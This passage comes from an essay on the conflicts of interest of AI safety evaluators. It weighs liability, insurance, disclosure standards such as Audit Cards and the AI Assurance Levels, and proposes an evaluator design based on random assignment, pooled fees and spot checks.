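s ≤ q(L + F).

Suppose the chance of exposure is 10% and exposure drives away 24% of the business, as it did at ChuoAoyama. Without damages, the certifier can afford to refuse a client worth up to 2.4% of its future profit. If damages equal all of its future profit, the limit rises to 12.4%. Lawsuits may also raise the chance of exposure, because a court can order the certifier to hand over files that readers would never see.

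Liability is a weaker deterrent once damages exceed what the certifier can pay. A small evaluator that a $20 million judgment would bankrupt has no more to fear from a $20 billion one. Liability may also lead it to write vaguer reports or refuse risky work. Partnership on AI wants evaluators to carry professional indemnity insurance where the market offers it, which would compensate victims but move part of the cost away from the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend considering a gentler measure, having the lead auditor sign the findings personally, which puts that person's reputation at risk as well as the firm's. They cite evidence from financial auditing that this improves results.

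Under Weil's plan for mandatory liability insurance, the insurer would assess the developer's risk or hire a specialist to do it. Suppose a developer has a 3% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer that covers this would pay $30 million a year on average. If it accepts a careless estimate of 1% and charges $12 million, it loses an average of $18 million a year. The insurer must pay for the damage no matter whom the public blames, whereas an evaluator that sold the same estimate for a fee would suffer only if readers traced the disaster back to it.

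This stops working for the largest disasters. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. An insurer with $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000, and it has little reason to investigate. Weil concedes this. For these risks, the essay proposes that insurers disclose their assessments and bear liability for false ones, and it keeps a role for public oversight.

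So far, insurers seem keener to avoid AI risks than to price them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover in total. Generative AI fails outright on three of the nine criteria the industry uses to judge whether a risk is insurable. Nobody knows how large the losses could be or how often they will occur, and insurers can't see what their clients are doing. One faulty model could also produce thousands of claims at once.

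A LawAI blog post expresses doubt that liability insurers could model AI risks accurately or get developers to reduce them, since similar efforts in cybersecurity were largely ineffective. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful, citing nuclear power. Insurers with very little data once estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. But this is a single success, in an industry whose reactors changed slowly. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, although the research predates the job.

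Trout acknowledges that because insurers pay for legal liability, they sometimes find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent harm. In some cyber cases, those lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company. A large developer could also insure itself through a subsidiary, so it would again be choosing who checks it. Trout prefers a mutual insurer that developers own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and would want them investigated properly, though all the developers might still prefer to keep bad news from the public.

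An insurer could be a useful reader of the evaluator's full report, even if it can't set an exact price. It could see the report in confidence, and unlike most readers, it would lose money by believing a false one.

### Asking readers to believe less

An evaluator can also limit its claims to what readers have reason to accept. METR's November table of redacted evidence did this by showing roughly where the gaps were. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows the AI Evaluator Forum's standard and states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Developers may not remove results just because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also discloses which versions of a model it tested, whether its access was insufficient, and whether the developer paid for the work.

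When an evaluator says a redaction was immaterial, readers have to trust that statement too. They would learn more if the evaluator gave one conclusion based only on the public evidence and another based on everything it saw. They would then know how much of the verdict depended on trust, as they did with METR's review of Anthropic's February report.

Disclosing that an evaluation took place would also make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but not of the evaluation's purpose and dates, so a withdrawal would at least be visible.

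*Audit Cards* proposes a standard format for the facts that readers need to interpret a report, including who the auditors were, what access they had, and how the developer chose and paid them. The analysis behind it scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.30 for explaining their limitations, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero on selection and payment, including every report from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. These scores measure disclosure rather than quality, and practice has improved since, but a sentence about who paid would have been easy to add.

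Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how strong a conclusion the auditor's access can support. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it can support | What it can't rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing through the model's ordinary interface, plus a few internal documents | No dangerous ability appeared in standard tests | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
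| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, logs, decision records and staff | The company followed its own policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and the authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
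| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspection of chips and facilities by several separate teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be lying. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with heavy investment.

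METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1. Its November assessment of Anthropic is harder to place, because the interviews and internal data resemble AAL-2, but METR never received the unreleased models to test. A single label could therefore hide a serious gap in what METR was able to test. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it couldn't see. This would give the company a stronger reason to grant access.

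The levels describe how far the auditor had to trust the company. A higher level can still require readers to take more on trust from the auditor, because an auditor with deeper access usually sees more evidence that it can't publish. Brundage and colleagues address this at AAL-3, where someone other than the company has to pay, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

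Cryptography can replace trust only for narrow facts, such as whether a file has changed since a certain date or whether a particular program ran on a particular chip. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model inside a sealed area of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. They tried it only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Proof that a test ran correctly wouldn't show that the test was good or that a low score means a low risk.

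### A combined design for an AI evaluator

The earlier commercial evaluator depends on four developers and values their fees and access equally, so s is 25%. With a 0.75% chance that a false "low risk" verdict is exposed, the evaluator risks about 33 times as much by refusing a developer that verdict as by granting it.

Suppose a public body keeps a list of accredited evaluators and picks one at random for each developer. The appointment lasts two years, and neither side can end it early or renew it. All developers pay into a pool, which pays the evaluator a flat fee. An angry developer can then no longer affect the evaluator's fees, only the 12.5% of value that comes from the evaluator's access. The contract guarantees that access, but the developer could still answer slowly or send incomplete files. If this removes 40% of the access's value, s falls to 5%.

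Three checks raise the chance of exposure:

- Inspectors open one file in four without warning, which gives the 15% chance of catching a false attestation calculated above.
- The public body sends a second evaluator to repeat one evaluation in five, chosen after the original report is final. It recognises a false attestation half the time, which gives a 10% chance.
- Every file becomes public after three years, and outside readers have a 10% chance of recognising a false attestation that everyone else missed.

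If the checks are independent, the chance that the false attestation survives inspection, the second evaluator and ordinary events is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.9925, or about 76%. That makes q about 24%. Opening the files adds about 6 percentage points after allowing for the delay, so q is effectively 30%.

With s at 5% and q at 30%, honesty pays if exposure would cost the evaluator at least 17% of its future business. ChuoAoyama lost 24%, and an evaluator that the public body struck off its list would lose nearly everything. Neither half of the design works nearly as well alone. The lottery and the pool without new checks would leave s far above q. If the checks were added without changing who chooses and pays the evaluator, exposure would have to destroy at least 84% of its business for honesty to pay.

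The cost should be manageable. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, so repeating one in five adds about $200,000 to the average cost per audit. Even the smallest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's plan, $10 million per developer, would pay for several such audits a year and leave some money for inspectors. Finding enough evaluators for the lottery would be harder. Developers and evaluators could start voluntarily with second evaluations, sealed files and audit cards, but a developer that can withdraw from a lottery still has some power over the evaluator chosen.

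The inspectors' 60% success rate is probably the most optimistic of these guesses. Inspectors can tell from a file that an evaluator invented a result or ignored a warning. But if an evaluator interprets ambiguous evidence in a developer's favour to please it, the file will look much like an honest evaluator's. If inspectors recognise only 10% of such cases, q falls to about 19%, and honesty pays only if exposure costs the evaluator at least 26% of its business.
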